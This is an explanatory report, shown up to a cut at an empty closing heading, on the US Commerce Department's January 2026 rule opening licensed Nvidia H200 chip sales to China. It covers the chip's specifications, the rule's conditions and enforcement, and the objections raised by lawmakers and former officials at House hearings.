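# The criticism by US lawmakers and former officials of the approval of Nvidia H200 sales to China

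## The H200 chip and US export controls before 2026

On 13 January 2026 the US Commerce Department opened a licensing path for sales of the H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip for artificial intelligence (AI), to China. The next day lawmakers of both parties and former officials told a House hearing that the sales would erode America's lead in AI and strengthen China's military. The former officials included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term.

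### What an AI chip does

The H200 is a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia's Hopper generation. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and making or using one mostly involves multiplying grids of numbers together. GPUs replaced ordinary processors in AI because they do many small multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

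During training, chips run text or images through a model, measure how wrong the output is and adjust the model's weights, repeating this for weeks. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into a phase that reads the request ("prefill") and a phase that writes the answer ("decode"). Training and prefill process many tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory in many multiplications, and the usual limit is how fast it can calculate. Decode produces one token at a time because each token depends on the one before it, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip moves data to and from its memory.

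When an H200 runs a model for a single user, memory bandwidth limits decode far more than computing speed does. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each fits in the chip's 141 gigabytes of memory. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes to generate each token, and at 4.8 terabytes a second it can do so about 69 times a second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H200 can do nearly 2,000 trillion a second, enough for about 14,000 tokens. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time. Operators narrow the gap by answering many users in one batch, since a single reading of the weights serves all of them. Batching helps only up to a point, because each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip must read separately. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this part of the work stays limited by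 memory bandwidth whatever the batch size.

Training a leading AI model takes many chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, Chris McGuire calculates a country's output of compute (the computing power available to train and run models) by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number of chips. According to McGuire, the compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Buyers can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, also a think tank, estimates that by the end of 2025 customers had installed about 1.46 million H20s, the weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to fit earlier US limits on sales to China. By the institute's speed figures, those H20s together are about as fast as 218,000 H200s. Buyers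 who use more, weaker chips need more electricity, floor space and networking. Chips also have to exchange results constantly while they train a model, so export controls came to target the speed of the links between them, called the interconnect, as well.

### How the rules measure a chip

US export rules rate a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula, as Del Sozzo and colleagues give it, is

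TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation: a chip works faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, at some cost in accuracy, and multiplying by the length puts the two on one scale. Where a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts.

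NVIDIA's specifications for the H200 list 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. This figure assumes "sparse" data, in which half the values are zero in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. TPP counts only dense data, so the formula uses half the listed figure (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The 16-bit figure, also halved, gives the same result (989.5 × 16 = 15,832).

The Institute for Progress uses a figure of 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits for the H20, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a technical paper on metering compute, lists 148 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying the trillions of operations a second by the number of bits gives 2,368 in both cases.

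The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, based on their published specifications. The figure cited in Washington was a little lower. The Institute for Progress called the H200 "almost 6x as powerful" in its summary, while McGuire wrote of "over six times more processing power". The lower figure may come from confusing "times as powerful" with "times more powerful", since a chip 6.7 times as fast as another is 5.7 times faster.

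The H200's memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes a second, less than a quarter higher than the H20's 3.9 or so. A Chinese company that replaced H20s with H200s would gain a great deal in training but much less, per chip, in inference (generating answers). The Institute for Progress itself describes the H20 as highly competitive on price for some inference work.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, stands above both. The table sets its flagship, the B300, beside the two Hopper chips.

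| Chip | Generation | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 296 | 2,368 | about 3.9 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 4,500 | about 56,000 | about 8 |

The B300's TPP is derived from ratios in Del Sozzo and colleagues, who put it at 3.54 times the H200's and 23.6 times the H20's. That TPP is based on the B300's performance with 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips support and Hopper chips do not. At 8 bits, its lead over the H200 shrinks to about 2.3 times. The Institute for Progress argued in December 2025 that TPP is a misleading way to compare chip generations, because developers were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic to train large models. This argument weakens as developers learn to train large models at 4 bits.

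### How an export licence works

US export controls usually require a company to get a licence before it exports a controlled chip. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the executive branch authority over exports with both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, with technical thresholds, and a separate Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence on security or foreign policy grounds. Companies apply to BIS to ship controlled chips to China, and BIS chairs a review process that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the research arm of Congress. ECRA also calls for licensing procedures that assess a proposed export's effect on the US defence industrial base, according to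 the same service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

Reviewers start from a stated policy for the type of good and the destination. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no lean towards refusal. The two policies differ less than their names suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that BIS made clear in October 2023 that it could still consider and approve individual cases under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review does not guarantee a licence. Much of the practical effect of the policy is on whether companies apply at all. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to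 case-by-case review, BIS forecast that the change would bring 100 more applications a year. BIS could make the change without first publishing a draft for comment because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but BIS can still control them under the foreign direct product rule, which can cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. A licence governs the movement of a chip, but before 2026 the rules let Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad and use them over a network. This practice, called remote access, comes up in most of the later disputes over enforcement.

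### From the first controls to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its first limits on AI chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restated that the purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. It gave particular weight to AI models that could improve the design and use of advanced weapons. BIS added that it had focused on cutting-edge technology to avoid undercutting American technological leadership or interfering unduly with trade, a statement that both sides of the H200 dispute can cite in their favour.

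The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100, met both conditions. Nvidia kept their processing speed for AI work, cut their interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models on H800s.

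The H200 has the same processor and TPP as the H800, which needed no licence for about a year. Its memory is larger and somewhat faster than that of any chip Nvidia had lawfully sold to China, but its equal TPP complicates the claim, which McGuire makes like others, that it is "the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China". Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the gap between the best American chip and the best exportable one is 3.54 times both under the 2022 rule and once China may buy the H200. By that measure, the approval undid the 2023 tightening and returned the controls roughly to their 2022 level.

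The tightening came in October 2023. BIS dropped the interconnect test that Nvidia had designed around, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, and relied instead on TPP and on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Density matters because a designer could otherwise slip under a speed limit by splitting one large processor into several small ones. Applications for China fell under a presumption of denial. In the version of the thresholds that Del Sozzo and colleagues set out, control begins at a TPP of 4,800 for any chip, at 2,400 for chips of moderate density and at 1,600 for denser ones. (When the Institute for Progress puts the H200 at almost ten times the limit, it is evidently dividing by 1,600.)

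Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and the thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could reduce the chip's processing power and keep its fast memory. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that such chips use, but not when it was already packaged with a processor. Nvidia sold many H20s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a million were produced in 2024, a figure the Institute for Progress uses.

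Policy then changed direction several times within a year. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have rationed AI chips across most of the world, partly to stop China obtaining them through third countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May. That spring BIS also told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. By August BIS had agreed to grant the licences, on the unusual condition that the US government take 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether the government had legal authority to take this share.

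After the United States allowed H20 sales to China again, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip and officials urged companies to avoid it. By December 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators had banned its import. Nvidia meanwhile wanted to sell China a better chip. One candidate was the B30A, a Blackwell chip with about half the performance of the B300. In November 2025 Trump ruled out Blackwell sales to China, saying that only the United States would have the most advanced chips.

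The H200 was a middle option between the two. On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers" in China and elsewhere, that AMD and Intel would receive similar permission, and that the United States would collect 25%. Reports differed on what the 25% applied to. Reuters described a fee on the sales, while MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, described a share of the profit, which would be a much smaller sum. Trump added that China's president, Xi Jinping, had responded positively.

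Trump's announcement, a post on social media, did not specify how many chips Nvidia could sell, and it mentioned security conditions without listing any. He wrote that the Commerce Department was still "finalizing the details". The rule came out five weeks later, on 13 January, and set the terms under which exporters could apply for licences. The law firm Covington summarised it in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

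## What the January 2026 rule allowed

The rule changed how BIS judges applications to sell certain AI chips to China, but did not itself approve any sales. BIS can still refuse an application that meets every condition. By 24 February, almost six weeks after the rule took effect, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By July, BIS had issued licences and Nvidia had made a few deliveries, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China*.

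The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) briefly justified the change as necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capability from overtaking that of the United States. It did not explain how selling H200s would help America lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, came closer to an argument in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), where he said that controls should evolve with technology and that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. His defence depends heavily on whether BIS can enforce those conditions.

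### Which chips and which buyers

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the rule | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 to 21,000 | 5,800 to 6,200 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 56,000 | about 8,000 |

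The ranges for the MI325X, AMD's rival to the H200, come from a tariff proclamation that Trump signed on 14 January. The proclamation defines the chips it covers by narrow brackets of speed (TPP) and bandwidth, which Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out. The upper speed bracket runs to 21,100, but BIS names the MI325X as a chip that qualifies, so its TPP must be under the rule's limit of 21,000. BIS evidently set that limit just above the MI325X's TPP. The H200 could be almost a third faster and still qualify.

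The B300 fails both tests, and the older Blackwell B200, at 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, has a TPP of at least 36,000. Cut-down Blackwell chips come closer to qualifying, so it matters that a chip must pass both tests. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* mistakenly joins the two limits with "or". A chip with half the B300's speed and half its bandwidth, roughly what Nvidia planned for the B30A, would have a TPP of about 28,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000. It would pass under McGuire's wording but fails under the actual rule. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia could not use it for a new chip designed for China, as the H20 had been.

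The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from third countries and for transfers between companies inside China. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before it can send them to China, and the government collects its 25% when they enter the country.

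Sales to Chinese-owned firms outside China also stayed under the presumption of denial. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told a House committee on 14 January that a large Chinese company could not buy H200s for a data centre in Malaysia. This was slightly too strong, since a presumption of denial is not an outright ban. Kratsios presented the restriction as protection for American cloud companies. McGuire agrees that it protects them, but points out that it also means every chip sold to Chinese companies under the rule goes to China itself, where they can use it for training and other sensitive work. The restriction covers buying chips abroad but not renting them. Mayer Brown notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export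 controls to cloud services, the day before BIS announced the rule.

To get case-by-case review, the applicant, normally Nvidia or AMD, must supply nine certifications or promise to supply them before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies.

### US supply and foundry capacity

The applicant certifies, with supporting data, that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States for any of its advanced chips. Nvidia would break this promise if it kept American buyers of gaming processors waiting because it was making H200s for China. The applicant also certifies that the sales will not take up foundry capacity (production lines at contract chipmakers such as TSMC) that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users.

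In a letter the day after BIS announced this condition, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised it but doubted that exporters could meet it (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Making the rest would require a scarce type of high-bandwidth memory that Blackwell chips also use.

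In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), the Institute for Progress (IFP) reached different conclusions about existing stock and new production. It found only weak evidence that selling existing stock would deprive American customers. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, because buyers had moved on to Blackwell. However, Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at about $27,000, while online prices in America ran from about $30,000 to $34,000. Under IFP's test, one American customer who was willing to pay $27,000 but couldn't get a chip at that price would be enough to show harm.

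The evidence is much stronger for new production. The three big memory makers had sold out for 2026, and TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its most advanced lines was about three times capacity. In early March, Nvidia reportedly moved production from the H200 to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, to serve American customers. IFP calculates how much computing power the United States would lose from the memory each chip needs. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a B200 uses eight, so each H200 made for China can displace up to 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200. The United States would then lose 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations a second for every 1,979 trillion that China gains, or about 1.7 times as much. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers cannot raise output at all.

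McGuire argues that applying the rule faithfully would block most or all exports, while applying it loosely would protect nothing. IFP's findings suggest a middle outcome, in which BIS lets Nvidia sell the chips it already had, which would still be a lot, and refuses most of those it would have to make. That outcome would also put in doubt the sale of the roughly 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had reportedly produced for China by early March, which IFP thinks probably took capacity from American customers.

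BIS could check more of what applicants certify than some critics acknowledge. It reserved the right to confirm certifications by any method it considers appropriate, and IFP drew up questions that BIS could put to applicants, TSMC and the memory makers. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), holds instead that BIS has no way to verify the supply promises unless delayed American customers complain. It would be harder to prove that an exporter knew its certification was false, and McGuire doubts that the Commerce Department could ever do so. Nvidia cannot know what TSMC would have done with a production line that Nvidia did not use, so it could sign a false certification in good faith.

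### The 50% cap

The amount of a given chip that an exporter sends to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The US total covers shipments from the first one to the date of the application.

If Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers, it may ship a total of 500,000 to China. If it has already shipped 300,000 of those, its next application can cover at most 200,000. If it later ships another 100,000 to American customers, the limit for China rises by 50,000. In BIS's introduction to the rule the limit is in chips, while in the binding text it is in total processing performance (TPP). For a single model the two limits are equivalent, because every H200 has the same TPP of 15,832.

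The cap therefore limits China to a third of the two countries' combined supply of a product, but sets no absolute quantity. Each model has its own allowance, so a second eligible chip raises the total China can receive. The rule also sets no limit per buyer, although officials later discussed a cap of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).

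Nvidia does not publish its H200 sales by country, so outsiders have had to estimate the ceiling. IFP and *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), both start from the research group Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, and both assume that about half were H200s. IFP assumes that 75% went to the United States and gets a ceiling of about 787,500 for China; CNAS assumes 85% and gets 850,000. McGuire starts from about two million H200s sold to American customers and gets about a million. CNAS says the ceiling would reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed every chip under the thresholds, including the H100, but it expects licences only for the two chips that the tariff covers.

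IAPS expected the ceiling to rise at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter. That would require 300,000 new American sales a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the 23,000 H100s and H200s that IFP counted worldwide at the end of 2025. CNAS's view that the ceiling had more or less stopped rising seems better supported.

Kratsios cited the cap as proof that the administration was "not opening the floodgates". CNAS put China's own output for 2026 at the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s. Exports at the full cap would be about twice that.

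BIS can check the cap more easily than the supply promises, because the applicant must submit its shipment figures and BIS can compare them with invoices. The phrase "for end use in the United States" weakens that check, because cloud companies run data centres in many countries and an American address on an invoice does not prove where a chip ended up.

The cap also does little to bind BIS. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy, since the administration can approve exports above the cap or rewrite the rule at any time. McGuire worries about the precedent and calculates that the same formula, applied to Blackwell a year later, could let China buy 2.5 million GB300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell product.

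### Military users, customer screening and remote access

The applicant confirms that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also confirms that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale and that none of these users will get remote access. The condition does not mention the Defense Department's separate list of Chinese military companies, so being on that list does not by itself disqualify a buyer. Tencent, which McGuire names as a likely customer, was on it when BIS issued the rule.

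BIS can check a buyer's name against its own lists, but it has much more trouble with a buyer that looks civilian. Moolenaar used DeepSeek as his example in a second letter, dated 28 January (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). When Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, the company was on no American blacklist and nothing public marked it as a military supplier. Chinese military bodies later began using its models. Moolenaar concluded that the rule relies on exporters to make a judgement that Nvidia had already got wrong, and he wanted strict enforcement even if it ended H200 sales to China.

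DeepSeek is a better example of the military using a company's models than its chips. It publishes its models for anyone to download, so the army could run them without using DeepSeek's hardware. BIS tried to cover this route. A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees, and must not give barred users remote access to such models. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and has published many of its models, from publishing one it had trained on H200s. BIS would notice the publication but would struggle to show which chips Alibaba had used to train the model.

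For ordinary cloud customers, the rule depends on "know your customer" screening. The applicant obtains a description of the buyer's screening procedures and sends it to BIS, along with a list of the intended remote customers that are based in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Nearly all of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports that Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, made this point at the House hearing on 14 January and said the rules would give the Commerce Department a lot of new work.

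CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to report a customer against the wishes of the Communist Party, because Chinese law obliges companies to help the military and security services. Front companies are a further risk. According to CNAS, Huawei probably used a firm called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips. CNAS recommends technology that reports a chip's location, which could reveal that someone had moved the chip but not who was using it over a network.

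Committee members disagreed about how much to expect from these terms. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman, answered Democratic critics by pointing to the ban on military users and the controls on remote access, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China* (2026) reports. Bill Huizenga, another Republican, welcomed the rule but said its value would depend on the government's willingness to enforce it. Pottinger thought the ban on military use "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce".

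*Exclusive-Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump administration* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in early February the government was ready to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the screening terms as drafted. Nvidia replied that screening was not the issue, that it was only an intermediary, and that conditions had to be "commercially practical" or customers would turn to foreign suppliers. Six days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that Nvidia "must live with" the terms. He deferred to Trump when asked whether he trusted the Chinese to keep to them, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (Alper and Lawder, 2026) reports. Nvidia's resistance shows that the terms could cost it sales, but it is weaker evidence that they would keep the chips from the Chinese military.

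### Testing in a US laboratory

Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than the licence application states. The laboratory picks the sample itself, and the exporter sends the certificate to BIS. The laboratory must not have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can withdraw its approval of a laboratory at any time.

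BIS can enforce this condition more reliably than any other because the testing happens in the United States before export. A sample might miss a few stronger chips in a large batch, but Nvidia would risk a great deal and gain very little by including them. BIS's announcement described testing of "performance and security", but the rule has the laboratory check only technical specifications such as TPP, memory and interconnect speed. The certificate confirms that a chip is an H200 but provides no information about who will use it.

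### Enforcement after delivery

Once the chips are in China, BIS has to rely on inspections, penalties and the threat of refusing the next licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the conditions as difficult to audit and enforce at that stage. Kessler told Congress in July that buyers had to accept inspections and that BIS had refused some orders. He did not say whether any inspection had taken place, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that opposes the sales. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and look at its physical security, which the applicant also has to describe to BIS, but they would learn much less about who uses the chips remotely.

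In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) described BIS's enforcement resources as "spread too thin". He listed 299 positions, with 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas to cover the whole world, and asked Congress for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad.

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that this was too low to deter violators. A shipment of 10,000 H200 chips at $27,000 each is worth $270 million, so the fine for a large sale could still reach $540 million. But BIS would first have to discover and prove the violation, and it can collect from an American exporter far more easily than from a Chinese buyer that lied.

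The only remaining leverage is the threat of refusing further sales. IAPS gives it little weight because the H200 has no remote off switch and a company that can buy hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction may not need more. That reasoning depends on deals being very large. A buyer that receives chips in small batches and needs a new licence for each has a reason to admit inspectors and keep its promises. BIS could impose such an arrangement because the rule lets it decide the size of each licence.

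## Who objected, and what they asked for

On the morning of 14 January, less than a day after BIS announced the rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". All three witnesses argued against selling H200s to China. Nobody from Nvidia or the administration testified, although the White House's technology adviser defended the sales before another House committee the same day.

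Two of the three witnesses were former officials. Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and now chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Jon Finer was principal deputy national security adviser under Biden and is now a fellow at Yale Law School. The third witness, Oren Cass, is the founder and chief economist of American Compass, a conservative think tank that is sceptical of free-market economics.

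### Pottinger's three myths

Pottinger began his written testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), by asking members to imagine debating whether to sell China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet, or a prototype of the F-47, the next US fighter jet, for China to copy. He said members would laugh at the idea of debating such sales, but that the H200 decision was in essence a step towards outcomes like these.

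The comparison leaves out that a submarine's propulsion system has a military purpose, while most uses of an H200 are commercial. Pottinger therefore still had to show how much China's military would gain from chips sold to companies. He listed about a dozen military uses, from nuclear weapons and cyber warfare to training simulations, but did not estimate how much H200s would add to any of them. He also objected that the chips would help subsidised Chinese companies take business from American AI developers and cloud providers.

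Most of the testimony is about three arguments that Pottinger called myths. The first is that China's chip industry is only "nanoseconds" behind. The word came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race and soon afterwards revised this to say that China was nanoseconds behind. (In the remark that Pottinger quotes, Huang was talking about AI in general and not about chips.)

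Pottinger answered mainly with statements from China. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies. Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, said at a Tsinghua University meeting four days before the hearing that there was at most a 20% chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tencent's chief scientist said at the same meeting that the main bottleneck was production capacity. Chinese developers who wanted more chips had some reason to stress the shortage, but Xi had less obvious reason to exaggerate it to the Politburo.

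The second myth, which Pottinger called a fantasy, is that China would become "addicted" to American chips and give up making its own. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, had argued that sales would discourage Chinese rivals such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up, BusinessWorld reports. Pottinger quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had said a week earlier that China would import technology to catch up and perhaps take the lead.

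Pottinger considered the third myth, that America had already lost, the most dangerous, though he did not name anyone who believed it. He used it to introduce his recommendations:

- Let China spend hundreds of billions of dollars reinventing what America already has, as the Soviet Union had to respond to Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence research.
- Press the administration to reverse the H200 decision, and pass lasting restrictions so that no one can repeat it.
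- Close the gaps that let China make, buy or rent computing power.
- Persuade the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment.

He described the conditions in the new rule as a "valiant effort" by some people at the Commerce Department, but not nearly enough.

### Finer's case for continuity

Finer (2026), in *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, defended the policy that the approval had departed from, though he did not name the H200 or Nvidia. He presented the policy as the work of both parties. He credited the first Trump administration with taking the first steps on export controls and said the Biden administration had built on them with allies.

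Finer cited as evidence that the controls worked that Chinese officials had gradually moved them from a secondary complaint to the top of their list, alongside Taiwan. This is good evidence that the controls hurt China, but weaker evidence that they kept America ahead. Beijing had also tried to link the controls to trade disputes, but Finer said the Biden administration had refused because it considered such security measures non-negotiable.

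Finer asked the committee to keep the controls on chips and chipmaking tools from eroding, keep them out of trade talks with China, stay aligned with allies in the chip supply chain, and reduce American dependence on Chinese materials such as critical minerals. Reducing that dependence would also make it harder for China to extract concessions on the other requests. At the hearing, he doubted that the government could enforce the new rule's limits and warned that the rule set a "dangerous precedent" for exporting even more advanced chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

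### Cass and the administration's own plan

Cass opened with his main message, that advanced AI compute was essential to the economy and to new military capabilities, and that denying it to foreign adversaries was a matter of national security. He then said he had copied this message word for word from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. He said the administration had "inexplicably reversed course" and blamed business executives who put short-term profit above the national interest.

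Cass's quotation is accurate, but he left out part of the history. He credited the Trump administration with stopping sales of the weaker H20 and did not mention that by August 2025, within weeks of publishing the plan, it had agreed to allow them again. The plan's call to deny China "advanced AI compute" evidently did not cover every useful Nvidia chip, so the dispute is partly about whether the H200 counts as advanced.

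Cass gave three reasons why the sales matter. He said that a country's total computing power was becoming a key factor in what it could do, that America had about five times as much as China, and that chipmakers were already struggling to meet demand, so sales to China would also take supply from American companies. He also complained that the industry contradicted itself by arguing at times that American chips would dominate China permanently, and at other times that China was catching up so fast that Nvidia might as well make money while it could.

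### What committee members said

Mast, who chaired the hearing, compared chips with weapons. His committee reviews foreign sales of fighter jets, engines and missiles, and he wanted Congress to have a similar role when a chip sale could shift the military balance. In his opening remarks, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee as *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms Race* (2026), he said China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. He also acknowledged that not every chip sale was a military sale.

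Democrats attacked the decision directly. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the administration had used export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations", The Star reports. He also doubted that officials would choose the right customers, and pointed out that the Justice Department had just broken up a network that smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Brad Sherman asked whether America would sell China F-35 fighters for a 15% cut, which was the government's share in the earlier H20 deal; its share for the H200 was 25%. Jim Costa said the ban on military use "rings hollow" because China has a national strategy of removing the barriers between civilian and military technology, Nextgov reports.

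Gabe Amo, another Democrat, went furthest, accusing Trump of "sabotaging our national security" by selling technology to the highest bidder. He also linked the decision to Trump's conduct towards Venezuela and Greenland, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan outrage after Trump greenlights Nvidia chips to China*. That headline overstates how far the parties agreed. Republicans at the hearing shared the worry about China, but those quoted in press accounts did not ask Trump to reverse his decision. Michael McCaul said America could not sell "military-grade AI technology" to China, but did not mention the H200. Mast and Bill Huizenga praised parts of the new rule.

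Nvidia responded in a statement that day, saying that selling to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department struck "a thoughtful balance" and would support American jobs.

### The White House's defence

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the administration's defence at a hearing of the House Science Committee's research and technology subcommittee. The hearing was about the AI Action Plan, which Cass was quoting elsewhere in the Capitol complex. Kratsios did not mention the H200 in his opening statement, according to *Transcript* (2026), by Lima-Strong of the news site Tech Policy Press, but members asked him about it.

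Rich McCormick, a Republican from Georgia, was the clearest defender of the sales in either hearing. He was glad that China could buy the chips, because this would keep American technology the industry standard, as VHS was after it beat the Betamax video format. He also thought the fear of copying was exaggerated, since a country that copies is always behind.

Kratsios agreed, but his own argument was that the important question was who had the most advanced chips, and that neither Blackwell nor its successor, Rubin, would be available to China. He called the H200 "suboptimal" and cited the cap on exports and the protection for American customers. When McCormick asked about the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority, Kratsios took no position on it but said that BIS already had the powers it needed.

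Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist who has designed chips, asked Kratsios whether China could use H200s to design nuclear or biological weapons, or to run military logistics. Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do all of this. Foster said that China had stolen some of them, and that "more is better". He then asked whether there was a plan to stop bad actors from using Western data centres anonymously. Kratsios said officials had "visibility into the end users" who applied for export licences. Foster asked whether that meant they would know when a customer who claimed to be developing drugs was developing nerve agents. Kratsios did not answer directly, and repeated that existing chips could do such work.

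His two defences are hard to reconcile. A cap on H200s does little to prevent the work Foster described if China's existing chips are enough for it, and the cap is an important safeguard only if the number of chips matters, as Foster argued.

### The letters

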